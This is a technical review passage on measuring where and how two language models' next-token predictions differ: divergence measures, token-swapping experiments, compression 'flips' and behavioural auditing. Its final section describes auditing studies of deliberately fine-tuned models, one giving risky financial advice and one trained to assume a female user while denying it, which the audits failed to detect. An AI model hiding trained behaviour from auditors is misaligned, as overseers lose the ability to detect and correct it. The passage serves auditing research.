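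The number of changed positions is not a reliable measure of improvement. DAPO changed more positions than SimpleRL and raised accuracy more. In *The Imitation Game*, however, GRPO changed far fewer positions than supervised fine-tuning but produced the larger gain in average general reasoning for both Qwen models.

Several of the studies discussed so far report how often two models' top tokens differ, or give enough to work it out:

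| Pair | Top tokens differ | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b and its chat version | 22.3% | Lin and colleagues |
| Before and after supervised fine-tuning | 21.1% | Zhang, Liao and colleagues |
| DeepSeek R1 models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters | 10.8% | Fu and colleagues |
| Before and after GRPO | 4.9% | Zhang, Liao and colleagues |
| Before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics | about 4% | Zhang, Lu and colleagues |

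By this standard, 8% would be low for a base model and its chat version, and high for a model compared before and after reinforcement learning. The rate also depends on the kind of text. Mathematical answers contain many digits and symbols that any competent model can predict, so two models may well disagree more often on open-ended requests.

### New first choices, old candidates

When a trained model has a new top token, the base model usually already ranked that token highly. The Qwen Pilot Team took the positions with JS above 0.1 and checked where the base model ranked the trained model's top token. It was among the base model's top three at over 90% of these positions after SimpleRL and over 80% after DAPO.

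However, those figures include the positions where the top token did not change, about 30% of the total. Among the remaining positions, the new top token had previously ranked second or third in about 86% of cases after SimpleRL and 71% after DAPO. This is still a large majority, but after DAPO more than a quarter of the new top tokens may have previously ranked lower than third.

At high-divergence positions, only about 5% of the DAPO model's top tokens had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, and almost none of the SimpleRL model's did. Supervised fine-tuning promoted such unlikely tokens more often.

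The team describes reinforcement learning as selecting among plausible tokens rather than inventing new ones. That is a fair summary for a single position, but because probabilities multiply over a whole answer, the base model may practically never produce a complete answer even when it gives every token a plausible probability. If an answer depended on twenty choices, each with probability 0.3 under the base model, the base model would make all twenty about once in 29 billion attempts. The team also notes that promotions of unlikely tokens, though rare, may be disproportionately important.

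### Beginnings, endings and sentence openings

In Lin and colleagues' comparison, disagreement was strongest at the start of an answer and then declined. After the first five or so tokens, the chat model's choice had an average rank below 5 in the base model's ranking of possible tokens, and by the end of long answers the base model gave it a probability close to 1. This may be because the opening establishes what kind of text is being written, so once an answer has begun in an assistant's voice, the base model can continue in it.

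The Qwen Pilot Team found a similar peak at the start and a smaller one at the end. They connect the early peak with choosing an approach to the problem, and the late one with formatting the final answer and deciding to stop. These are averages, though. Individual answers varied widely and had isolated peaks throughout, so examining only the first tenth of each answer would miss many of them.

The two studies also define location differently, which affects the shape of the curves. Lin and colleagues count tokens from the start of the answer, so their average at token 1,000 includes only answers at least that long, which may be answers to harder questions. The Qwen Pilot Team divides each token's location by the length of the answer. This keeps every answer in every average, but it groups token 50 of a short answer with token 500 of a long one.

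The decline does not hold for every pair. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, generated answers to mathematics and science questions with a 32-billion-parameter model that writes out long chains of reasoning. They compared its tokens with the top choices of three 1.5-billion-parameter models: a base model, an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model. Disagreement with the base and chat models fell to about 20%, then rose again to about 30% and stayed there. Disagreement with the small reasoning model was low from the beginning. All three small models are the same size, so the difference in size from the large model cannot by itself explain why disagreement rose again.

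Much of this disagreement came at the start of sentences. Disagreement fell from around 40% at the first token to around 15% a few tokens later. Frequent words at these positions included "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively".

Li, Yang and colleagues take the renewed rise as a sign that reasoning ability is less superficial than the ability to follow instructions. The evidence seems too weak to show this, because a model that often opens sentences with "Wait" would continue to differ from one that doesn't, however long the answer became and whether or not the habit helped it reason. The rise better supports a practical conclusion, that sentence openings in a reasoning model's answer are worth checking all the way through.

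The locations also move during training. The Qwen Pilot Team saved checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model during DAPO training and scored them all on the finished model's answers. Divergence grew fastest at the positions where it was already highest. But the set of high-divergence positions grew more similar to the final set only gradually, until a sharp rise near the end. Comparing with a half-trained model may therefore be a poor guide to where the finished one will differ.

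### Changes where the base model was confident

As the previous section described, the base model's uncertainty predicts disagreement well, and the Qwen Pilot Team's results partly support this. The models were confident at most positions with low divergence. The base model had been uncertain at most of the positions with high divergence after SimpleRL.

DAPO's high-divergence positions, by contrast, covered a wide range of entropies, including many where the base model had given another token high probability. The upper clip limit may explain this. In two training runs that differed only in that limit, the run with the higher limit had a larger share of high-divergence positions where the base model's entropy was low. A higher limit seems to give training more room to overturn a confident prediction.

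This is in slight tension with the 95% that Zhang, Lu and colleagues reported for entropy as a predictor of high KL, but the two results can both be true. Zhang, Lu and colleagues scored text written by the base model, while the Qwen Pilot Team scored the trained model's text, which is more likely to contain choices the base model would not have made. The training recipes and measures also differed, and a ranking that is right 95% of the time still has exceptions.

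The exceptions matter most to an engineer who uses a small model's uncertainty to decide when to call a larger one. That rule misses positions where the small model is confident but wrong, and the number of such positions depends on how the two models came to differ.

### Why the word itself is a poor guide

Searching for words like "However" and "wait", which keep appearing in these results, can't reliably replace a comparison with the second model, because the same token can have high divergence at one position and low divergence at another. In the Qwen Pilot Team's data, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions after DAPO, yet divergence was low at the great majority of its occurrences.

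"The" appears often among high-divergence tokens because it is common. Suppose that in every 1,000 tokens, "the" occurs 50 times and has high divergence at 4% of those positions, while "wait" occurs twice and has high divergence once. "The" then accounts for two high-divergence positions and "wait" for one, although a given "wait" is 12.5 times as likely to have high divergence. Several of these papers use word clouds, which show these counts. Dividing each count by the number of times the word occurs is more useful.

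Even that figure is an average over contexts. In "Sadly, the shop is closed", almost any model gives "the" a high probability after "Sadly,". At the start of an answer, the same word might replace "Yes" or "No" and turn a direct reply into an explanation. The divergence depends on what else each model might have written there, which can't be determined from the word in the text alone.

Lists of shifted words are also easy to over-interpret. In *The Imitation Game*, the frequent shifted tokens after supervised fine-tuning included "requested", "allowed", "algorithm" and "grid", and those after GRPO included "count", "sum", "operation" and "determined". Zhang, Liao and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning largely taught the surface style of the training data, while GRPO adjusted the reasoning. But "grid" and "algorithm" could belong to a solution as easily as "count" and "sum", and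 the GRPO list comes from only about two positions in every thousand.

### What an average over whole texts can hide

A single number for a pair of models is convenient, and Kishino and colleagues provide a scale for it. Besides the medians mentioned earlier, their results in bits per byte include means and several other comparisons:

| Comparison | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in pretraining | 0.011 | 0.014 |
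| The same small model trained from different random seeds | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| A base model and its fine-tuned version | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| A model before and after 8-bit compression | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 | 5.3 |

Kishino and colleagues estimate the entropy of the texts at about 0.71 bits per byte, and the median for fine-tuned pairs is a little over half of that. The mean is nearly four times the median because a few of the 66 pairs were extremely far apart, so "a typical fine-tuned pair" is a loose standard. The texts come from one large general collection, and they did not test how the values change on other kinds of text.

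Two models can have a low average KL and still differ greatly at the positions that matter. Suppose two models agree perfectly at 990 of 1,000 positions and have a KL of 2 at the other ten. The average is 0.02 per token, or about 0.007 bits per byte if a token takes four bytes. That is less than the typical difference between two checkpoints late in the same training run. Yet a KL of 2 is about six times the KL in the earlier example, where one model usually complied with a request and the other usually refused. A second pair of models with a KL of 0.02 at every position would have the same average but no position worth examining.

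Small changes at many positions can also produce a large estimate, because the estimate depends on how the gap between the two models' total log-likelihoods varies from text to text. Suppose that half the texts are code and half are prose, that each code text has 240 tokens, and that fine-tuning lowers the logprob of every code token by 0.1 but doesn't affect prose. The gap is then 24 on each code text and zero on each prose text, which gives an estimate of about 0.11 bits per byte. That is close to the value for two models trained from different seeds, although no token's logprob has changed by more than 0.1.

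Kishino and colleagues found that compression moved different models of the same type in almost the same direction, which suggests a mild, systematic shift across many texts. Such a shift may be why 8-bit compression scores as high as fine-tuning.

For these reasons, *Sparse but Critical* plots the whole distribution of JS values and reports percentiles. Someone with less space can give the mean and the share of positions above two or three cut-offs. In the first example, the share above a KL of 1 would be 1% for one pair and zero for the other, a difference the mean hides.

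## Testing whether located positions change the outcome

A disagreement between two models at one position can change the result of a task only through the text that follows. We can calculate how quickly small disagreements produce different texts, but we need experiments to find out whether the answers also differ, such as swapping a token and letting a model continue.

### From one position to the whole text

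As noted earlier, the KL divergences at single positions add up to the KL over complete outputs. This chain rule has a short proof. Token probabilities multiply, so the log-ratio between two models $P$ and $Q$ for a text $y$ is a sum over positions:

$$\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}=\sum_t \ln\frac{P(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{Q(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

Averaging both sides over texts sampled from $P$ turns the left side into the KL over complete texts. On the right, averaging first over the token $y_t$, with the preceding text held fixed, turns each term into the KL at that position. The remaining average is over preceding texts sampled from $P$.

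If the average KL is 0.02 per position, a 1,000-token answer has a total KL of 20. An answer sampled from $P$ is then typically about $e^{20}$, or 485 million, times as likely under $P$ as under $Q$. Anyone with both models could tell which one generated the answer, but this ratio doesn't measure whether the answer is right.

Two identical models that draw their tokens independently will soon write different texts, so a fair comparison has to match their random draws as closely as possible. With the best matching, the probability that the models pick different tokens equals their total variation, as Felicio (2026) notes in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. In the shop example, both models can pick "Sadly" together 2% of the time, "No" 30%, "Yes" 10% and "The" 3%. They therefore agree 45% of the time, and the remaining 55% is the total variation.

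Suppose the total variation is only 0.01 at each of 1,000 positions. If the draws are matched token by token, the texts stay identical with probability

$$0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004$$

or about one time in 23,000. After just 69 tokens, the chance that they are still identical is down to a half.

However, two models can produce different text without behaving differently. Suppose that at every position one model chooses between two words with probabilities 0.50 and 0.50, and the other with 0.51 and 0.49. The total variation at each position is 0.01, so the matched texts almost always differ somewhere. But the KL at each position is only 0.0002, which adds up to 0.2 over 1,000 positions. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation over whole texts is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, here 0.32. This limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ between the models, so their chances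 of giving a correct final answer, for example, differ by at most 32 percentage points and may be equal.

Suppose instead that the second model has a 1% chance at every position of writing a particular word that the first model never writes. The total variation at each position is again 0.01, but nearly all of the second model's 1,000-token texts contain the word. This matters more if the word is an insult than if it is "indeed".

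### Swapping tokens while a model writes

*Sparse but Critical* reports the most direct test, which the Qwen Pilot Team calls cross-sampling. It works like this:

1. One model, the writer, produces an answer token by token.
2. Before each token, both models compute their next-token distributions for the text so far, and the program calculates the JS divergence.
3. If JS exceeds a threshold, the other model supplies the next token. Otherwise the writer does.
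4. Once the other model has supplied a set number of tokens, the budget, the writer finishes the answer alone.

In the forward direction, the base model writes the answer and the model trained by reinforcement learning supplies some of the tokens. In the reverse direction, the models swap roles. The team measured accuracy at many budgets, with 32 answers per problem.

The table counts only supplied tokens that differ from the ones the writing model had sampled. It covers Qwen2.5-32B with the two training recipes described earlier, SimpleRL and DAPO.

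| Benchmark | Recipe | Direction | Tokens changed per answer | Writer's own accuracy | Accuracy after the swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Forward | 38 (3.86%) | 8.23% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 (5%) | 25.52% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Forward | 280 (7.8%) | 8.23% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Reverse | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
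| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Forward | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 (4.73%) | 12.71% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Forward | 230 (6.47%) | about 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Reverse | 181 (9.89%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

In every forward row, the base model reaches roughly the trained model's accuracy, and in every reverse row, the trained model falls to the base model's level or below. On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 tokens from SimpleRL scored over 14%, compared with 12.71% for the SimpleRL model alone. The team suggests that the mixture avoids some of the trained model's mistakes. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a gap that small could also be chance.

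Accuracy changed gradually as the swap budget grew, so no single token accounts for the gain. The first few swaps already had a measurable effect. But the swaps always start at the beginning of the answer, so a larger budget also reaches later positions. The curves therefore can't separate the effect of the number of swaps from the effect of their position.

Although the percentages are small, the trained model supplied 410 tokens per answer for DAPO on AIME 2024, and 280 of them were changes. That is a lot of decisions to call critical, and some of the changes are just due to random sampling. Suppose the writer gives two tokens probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, and the other model gives them 0.35 and 0.65. Independent draws from the two models would differ 54.5% of the time, but two independent draws from the writer alone would differ 45.5% of the time.

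The threshold also varied. For the Qwen models it ranged from 0.03 to 0.1, depending on the recipe, benchmark and direction, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The team found the same pattern with a Mistral model, but the forward threshold there was 0.002, a fiftieth of the 0.1 that the paper elsewhere treats as high divergence. The Mistral experiment is therefore closer to a test of all noticeable disagreements than of the strongest ones.

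### How much follows from the design

With an unlimited budget, part of this result is built in. The mixture follows the supplying model wherever the two clearly differ, and elsewhere they barely differ, so the mixture is almost the supplying model itself. An appendix to *Sparse but Critical* makes this precise for swaps triggered by KL. If the supplying model takes over whenever KL exceeds $\varepsilon$, and $N_0$ is the number of positions left to the writer, then

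$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{mixture}\,\|\,\text{supplying model})\le \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

The proof applies the chain rule. The mixture and the supplying model are identical at swapped positions, so those positions contribute nothing. Each remaining position contributes at most $\varepsilon$.

As a guarantee, this is weak. With a threshold of 0.05 and 1,000 unswapped positions, the limit is 50, which rules out nothing. In practice the KL at unswapped positions is usually far below the threshold. If it averaged 0.0001, the total would be 0.1, and by Pinsker's inequality the accuracies could differ by at most 22 points. (The experiments use JS, for which the team's corresponding bound requires the skewed version described earlier.)

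It is therefore not very surprising that accuracy ends up near the supplying model's. The experiment is useful mainly because it measures how many changes this takes and shows that the gain does not require the many tiny differences below the threshold.

A control can help show whether the choice of positions matters. *Sparse but Critical* includes one for DAPO in the forward direction on AIME 2024, in which the trained model supplies tokens at random positions. At equal numbers of supplied tokens, accuracy rose much less than it did with the located positions. One version of the paper calls the improvement "slow", and the conference version calls it "minimal".

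The random-position control rules out that any few hundred tokens from the better model would be enough. But it counts all supplied tokens, including those that changed nothing. At most random positions, both models assign high probability to the same token, so most random swaps leave the text unchanged. The control therefore shows only that swaps must fall where the models differ to affect the outcome, which is nearly obvious. To test whether a changed token at a high-divergence position affects the outcome more than a changed token elsewhere, the control would have to match the number of tokens actually changed, for instance by swapping only at positions just below the threshold.

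The paper reports no such low-divergence control, and no control of any kind for the reverse direction. The fall in accuracy could therefore come partly from interrupting a model with another model's tokens, regardless of position. The forward results count against this explanation, because the interruptions helped there. A reverse control that changed the same number of tokens at other positions would test it more directly.

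A training experiment in the same paper gives some reason for caution. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and varied each token's weight according to how much the model's prediction there had changed since the previous update. One version gave the tokens with the largest changes up to 15% more weight, and another gave them up to 15% less. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 42.5% with ordinary training, 45.1% with the extra weight and 44.9% with the reduced weight. The team takes the gains as support for the idea that a targeted set of tokens drives improvement, but this is hard to reconcile with the opposite weightings working about equally well.

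### Testing one disagreement at a time

Cross-sampling changes many tokens in one answer, so it can't show which of them mattered. In their R2R experiment, Fu and colleagues examine each disagreement separately. The large model finishes the sentence once from each model's token, and a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, labels the disagreement "neutral" or "divergent".

In one of the paper's examples, the large model writes that a square is hard to compute and rewrites it, while the small model's token leads directly to a value. The judge labels this divergent. A direct calculation can also be correct, so "divergent" means a different approach, not necessarily a worse one.

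| Questions | Top tokens differ | Judged divergent | Share of disagreements judged neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% | 58% |
| Coding | 10.3% | 4.7% | 54% |
| General questions | 20.2% | 9.7% | 52% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% | 54% |

The last column is derived from the paper's counts. The neutral share hardly varies, although the models disagree three times as often on general questions as on mathematics. Counting every position where the top token changes would therefore give roughly twice the number of positions that matter by this test, whatever the subject.

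The result depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge missed one in five of the truly divergent cases and made no other errors, 6.1% of positions would truly diverge, and 57% of the disagreements would change the meaning, so it would be false that over half are neutral. If it mislabelled one case in ten in each direction, the overall rate would barely change, but about 80,000 individual labels would be wrong. Those errors would matter more than the overall rate to an engineer training a router on the labels.

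Stopping at the end of the sentence is also a compromise. Ideally, the large model would finish the whole answer from the small model's token, and a checker would compare the final results. Fu and colleagues prove that this version preserves quality, because every accepted token leaves a text that the large model could still complete equally well. They did not use it for labelling because it takes too much computation, and because a small router could hardly learn to predict effects thousands of tokens away.

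The sentence-level version does not provide that guarantee. For example, one model might write "let us list the cases" and the other "let us count the cases". A judge may well consider these sentences equivalent, but the first could lead to a list so long that the model runs out of space.

To check the shortcut, Fu and colleagues took 17 AIME problems that the large model had solved within 8,000 tokens. They kept the small model's token except where the judge found a divergence, and 16 of the 17 answers were still correct. The paper reports that the small model wrote only 3% of the tokens, but this must be the large model's share, since the method uses the small model's tokens by default and only 2.8% of mathematical positions were divergent. The check is encouraging, but it covered only 17 problems, all of which the large model could solve.

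Another reason to treat 4.9% as a low estimate for practical use is that the large model writes both continuations. The test therefore measures whether a strong model can recover from the small model's token, and the small model might not recover on its own. In use, a router with 56 million parameters predicts from the small model's output when to call the large one. It called the large model for 12.9% of tokens and raised the small model's accuracy 4.6-fold. That gain is better evidence than the labels that the selected positions affect results, because it was measured on finished answers. The 12.9% share may be higher than 4.9% both because the router makes errors and because the small model writes most of the context.

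The two experiments give conflicting evidence on whether harmless-looking changes affect accuracy. The Qwen Pilot Team observed that most of the base model's tokens in the reverse swaps looked reasonable, and that many seemed interchangeable with the originals, yet accuracy collapsed. Fu and colleagues' judge would probably have labeled many of those swaps neutral. Both findings can be true if a few of the 29 changes caused most of the drop in accuracy, or if changes that are harmless individually lower accuracy when combined. Reverting the swaps one at a time and sampling many full answers from each point could distinguish these explanations.

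### Changed answers in compressed models

Compressed models allow a different kind of test. To save memory, developers store a model's weights with fewer bits (quantization) or delete some of them (pruning), aiming for a copy that behaves like the original. One original can have dozens of copies that diverge from it by different amounts, so researchers can check whether the copies that diverge more also answer more questions differently.

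The best-known early study, *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), compared models with their quantized copies on seven benchmarks. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The researchers call these changes "flips", and the two kinds nearly cancelled out.

This happens even though a wrong answer to a four-option question has only one way to become right. A small disturbance changes the model's answer only if the probabilities of its top two options are close, and they tend to be closer when the model is wrong. For Llama-2-70B's chat version on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the average gap between them was 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. One 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

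Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. At those rates, 30 of its right answers become wrong and 53 of its wrong answers change. If 21 of those 53 become right, accuracy falls by only 0.9 points even though 51 answers have flipped. The other 32 change from one wrong option to another, so they don't count as flips.

On MMLU, KL and flips ranked the compressed models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.981 (1 would mean identical rankings). A high correlation was more likely because Dutta and colleagues calculated KL on the answer options of the same questions and because their models ranged from nearly unchanged to badly disturbed.

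Flips were more common where the model had to write out its reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, two of the quantization schemes flipped 12–30% of answers, compared with 2–4% on TriviaQA, which asks for short facts. Differences that compound over a longer text would produce this pattern, but the mathematics was also harder for these models, and harder tasks had more flips.

It is less clear whether flips signal worse answers. In open-ended conversations graded by GPT-4, the compressed copies of Llama-2-70B scored about 5% lower than the original. Some copies of the smaller models scored higher than their originals, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the grading. They describe flips as a warning that a model's behaviour has changed, though the change may or may not appear as lower quality.

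### What KL predicts about changed tokens

Felicio's newer and much larger study looks at individual tokens. Felicio made 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models and scored them by teacher forcing on five collections of text. Felicio also uses the word "flip", but applies it to any position where the top token changes, whether or not the change makes an answer right or wrong.

The share of changed top tokens was close to the average total variation. The ratio between them had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies, so an average total variation of 0.02 means that about 2% of the top tokens have changed. No theorem guarantees this relationship, but Felicio proves that the top token can change only if the total variation is at least half the gap between the original model's two highest probabilities. In the shop example, A's gap is 0.2, so the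 top token can change only if the total variation is at least 0.1.

KL is harder to convert into a number of changed tokens. If compression shifts every logit by a small amount, the gap between the top two logits changes in proportion to the shift, but KL grows with the square of the shift. The number of changed tokens therefore grows roughly with the square root of KL, so halving KL removes only about 30% of the changes.

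The conversion also depends on how the divergence is spread. Suppose one text has a KL of 0.01 at every position, and another has a KL of 1 at one position in a hundred and zero elsewhere. Both average 0.01, but the average square root is 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second, so the first should have far more changed tokens. Felicio found this effect in real data. At the same average KL, there were fewer changes on GSM8K, where a few tokens account for most of the divergence, than on ordinary prose.

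KL ranks copies of one model well on one collection of text. When two copies' numbers of changed tokens differed by at least 10%, KL ranked them in the wrong order in 0.2% of cases. When the two copies came from different models and texts, KL was wrong in 10.8% of cases, compared with 1.3% for total variation.

These rules come from disturbances that push logits in roughly random directions, whereas fine-tuning pushes them in particular directions. Felicio warns that the near-equality with total variation needs checking for fine-tuning. A comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version should count changed top tokens directly, which takes no extra model runs.

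In speculative decoding, every changed token matters regardless of meaning. A small model drafts several tokens and a large model keeps them up to the first one it rejects, so more agreement means faster output. When the models sample their tokens, the chance of keeping a draft token is exactly 1 minus the total variation. When they always take the top token, the large model keeps a draft token only if the top tokens agree. In tests with vLLM, Felicio predicted that agreement from total variation on fixed texts with an average error of 1.1–2.4%. So scores from teacher forcing carry over to text the models generate, at least for predicting whether the next token will match.

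### More changes, but better or worse?

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested whether KL predicts benchmark scores. They evaluated 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B on coding, mathematics, instruction following and other tasks. Across all versions, higher KL went with lower scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the original model, which are the ones people would normally choose between, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from chance.

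A simple identity explains how this can happen. Let $V$ be the number of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right, $f$ the share of these on which the compressed model is the right one, and $N$ the total number of questions. Then

$$\text{new score}=\text{original score}+\frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

With 80 such questions out of 1,000, the score stays the same if $f$ is 0.5 and falls by 0.8 points if $f$ is 0.45. Among the near-original versions, KL still correlated with $V$, at 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral, but it predicted $f$ poorly. KL thus tracked how many results changed, as in Dutta and colleagues' study, but not whether they improved.

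Nikolić and colleagues set the cut-off for "closest to the original" where the correlation with scores was no longer significant, so the lack of correlation below it is partly a result of that choice. They also tried defining the group as versions that keep at least 99% of the original's score, but restricting the range of scores weakens any correlation too. With only 16 or 17 models in each group, a modest relationship could easily be missed. The result held for 14 ways of measuring the difference, including the share of matching top tokens, so switching to another divergence is unlikely to make the prediction work.

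They also looked at single answers, which is closer to the purpose of locating positions. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the average KL was 8–22% higher for answers that failed than for answers that passed, too small a difference to identify the failures. When exactly one of two compressed models solved a problem, choosing the one with the lower KL was right 42–49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. This rule may mostly have selected the less compressed model, in which case the result depends more on which model was better at those problems than on the KL of a particular answer.

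Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B. On GSM8K, both pruned models had a KL of 0.10 from the original and nearly the same share of changed top tokens. But deleting the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other method, Wanda, raised it by 4.8.

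## Reading located positions for differences in behaviour

An auditor of a new model wants a description of what has changed, such as "it refuses more medical questions", and neither a benchmark score nor a KL value provides one. Kempf and colleagues tested whether they could get such descriptions by reading the positions where two models' predictions differ most. They found real differences, but most were in formatting and wording.

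### The fork-token experiment

The test compared the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview version from September 2025. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. Both versions scored one version's answers, and the researchers kept the positions with the highest entropy-adjusted KL, estimated from the top 20 logprobs.

Each version then sampled its 20 short continuations at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unadjusted. A language model judge proposed hypotheses from the two sets of continuations.

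The paper gives three examples. The first is the dollar-sign disagreement mentioned earlier, in an answer to a user who asked for the least-squares solution to a system of equations. The preview's double dollar sign puts the formula on its own line, and the stable release's single dollar sign keeps it within the sentence. The same matrix follows in both cases.

In the second example, the user asks for an anniversary message. The answer begins with a request for details and then starts to offer options. The preview introduces the first option with a heading, marked by hash signs, in all 20 continuations, while the stable release uses bold text in all 20. The options themselves are similar. This is fairly strong evidence of a habit, since a model that used headings only 86% of the time would use them in all 20 continuations only about 5% of the time.

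The third user has an Apple mouse that keeps disconnecting from a Linux computer. The preview gives its list of fixes a different heading almost every time, while 18 of the stable release's 20 continuations use nearly the same one, "How to Fix It (The Solutions)". Kempf and colleagues present this as a difference in variety. However, the stable continuations start with two hyphens, apparently part of a horizontal line, and the preview's start with hash signs. The score at a position depends only on the next token, so here it must reflect the choice between a line and a heading. The difference in variety comes later in the text and is visible only in the sampled continuations.

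In all three examples, the fork token is the one the preview prefers, which suggests that the preview generated the answers. If so, the test was less likely to find behaviours specific to the stable release.

### Two methods that read whole responses

In the paper's main experiments, both models answer the same 1,000 WildChat prompts, and a method compares the answers and proposes hypotheses of the form "model A does X more than model B". These experiments do not require logprobs.

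One method uses a language model and resembles *VibeCheck* (2024), which looks for differences in style and tests whether they predict which model wrote an answer and which answer people prefer. In Kempf and colleagues' version, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences within each pair of answers, and the clustering described earlier turns the lists into one-sentence hypotheses. The program hides the models' names before clustering, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" fall into the same cluster. It then assigns each hypothesis to the model that most of the differences in the cluster describe, and discards the cluster if that majority is smaller than 65%.

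The other method uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and comes from Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. When a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations $x$ as a longer list $a$, and to rebuild $x$ from it:

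$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ so that $\hat x$ is close to $x$. Training also penalises non-zero entries in $a$, so only a few are active for any token. Each entry, called a feature, then tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs. To name a feature, a language model compares ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't.

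The SAE method runs the two models' answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses an SAE with 65,536 features to process that model's activations, not those of the models under comparison. For each answer, the method takes each feature's highest activation across the tokens. It then calculates the share of each model's answers in which the feature is active, and a language model turns the features with the largest gaps between the two shares into hypotheses. When Jiang and colleagues used this method to compare Grok-4 with nine other models, the top hypothesis was that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous requests more often, by 20 percentage points.

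Kempf and colleagues changed one step by giving the reading model the prompt as well as the answer, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was "Should I help my friend?" or "Should I hurt my friend?"

To check the hypotheses, a judge read answers to 500 new prompts without knowing which model each hypothesis described. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge found the behaviour in either answer. Its accuracy is the share of those cases in which the judge picked the model that the hypothesis named. Reporting the two separately distinguishes a rare but reliable difference from a common but weak one, which can otherwise get the same score. For example, a behaviour with a frequency of 10% and an accuracy of 100% produces a 10-point gap between the models, and so does one with a frequency of 100% and an accuracy of 55%.

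The researchers tried both methods on three pairs of models. In two of the pairs, one model was a fine-tuned version with a known, deliberately trained behaviour:

| Pair | Difference | Language-model method | SAE method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B and a version trained on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Found | Found |
| The same | Much shorter answers (68 tokens on average, down from 496) | Found | Missed |
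| Gemma 2 9B and a version trained to assume a female user | The assumption | Missed | Missed |
| The two Gemini versions | More tables in the preview | Found | Found |
| The same | More mathematical notation in the preview | Only hinted at | Found |

The language-model method's hypothesis about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). Few everyday requests give a model a chance to recommend a reckless investment.

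A direct search of the Gemini pair's answers confirmed the rise in tables, from 0.7% of the stable release's answers to 13.9% of the preview's. The share of answers with LaTeX equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The language-model method described the preview as using tables "to present organized and structured information", whereas the SAE method identified the pipe and hyphen characters used in table markup. Three other language models rated how abstract these descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 5, with averages of 3.0 for the first and 1.33 for the second.

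### The assumption that neither method found

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained the Gemma model in the table for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They fine-tuned it on 500 questions where the user's gender mattered, with answers that suited a woman, and on other examples that taught it to deny knowing the user's gender. They also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, because training on a few narrow examples can leave traces that make a model unrealistically easy to audit. They warn that the model's behaviour often looks harmless, so the secret is hard to discover from its answers.

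Both whole-response methods instead found that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter and less detailed, and sometimes repetitive or incomplete. The language-model method also found more invented facts in those answers. These differences were real but were side effects of the training.

Kempf and colleagues then confirmed that the fine-tuning had worked. When a user asked what to wear to a wedding, the model answered as if the user were a woman. But few WildChat prompts resemble that question, and another language model classified only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to bring out this behaviour. For each of these, the original and fine-tuned models generated 200 answers. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, and the original model's rate was, if anything, slightly higher. A search through almost 20,000 prompts produced 513 better candidates, but the two models'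 rates on these were still nearly the same.

The judge was also inconsistent. Two answers about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing "especially for women", but the judge labelled only one of them as assuming a female user. Errors like this could hide a small difference, but they are unlikely to explain why two judges and two sets of prompts all showed so little difference.

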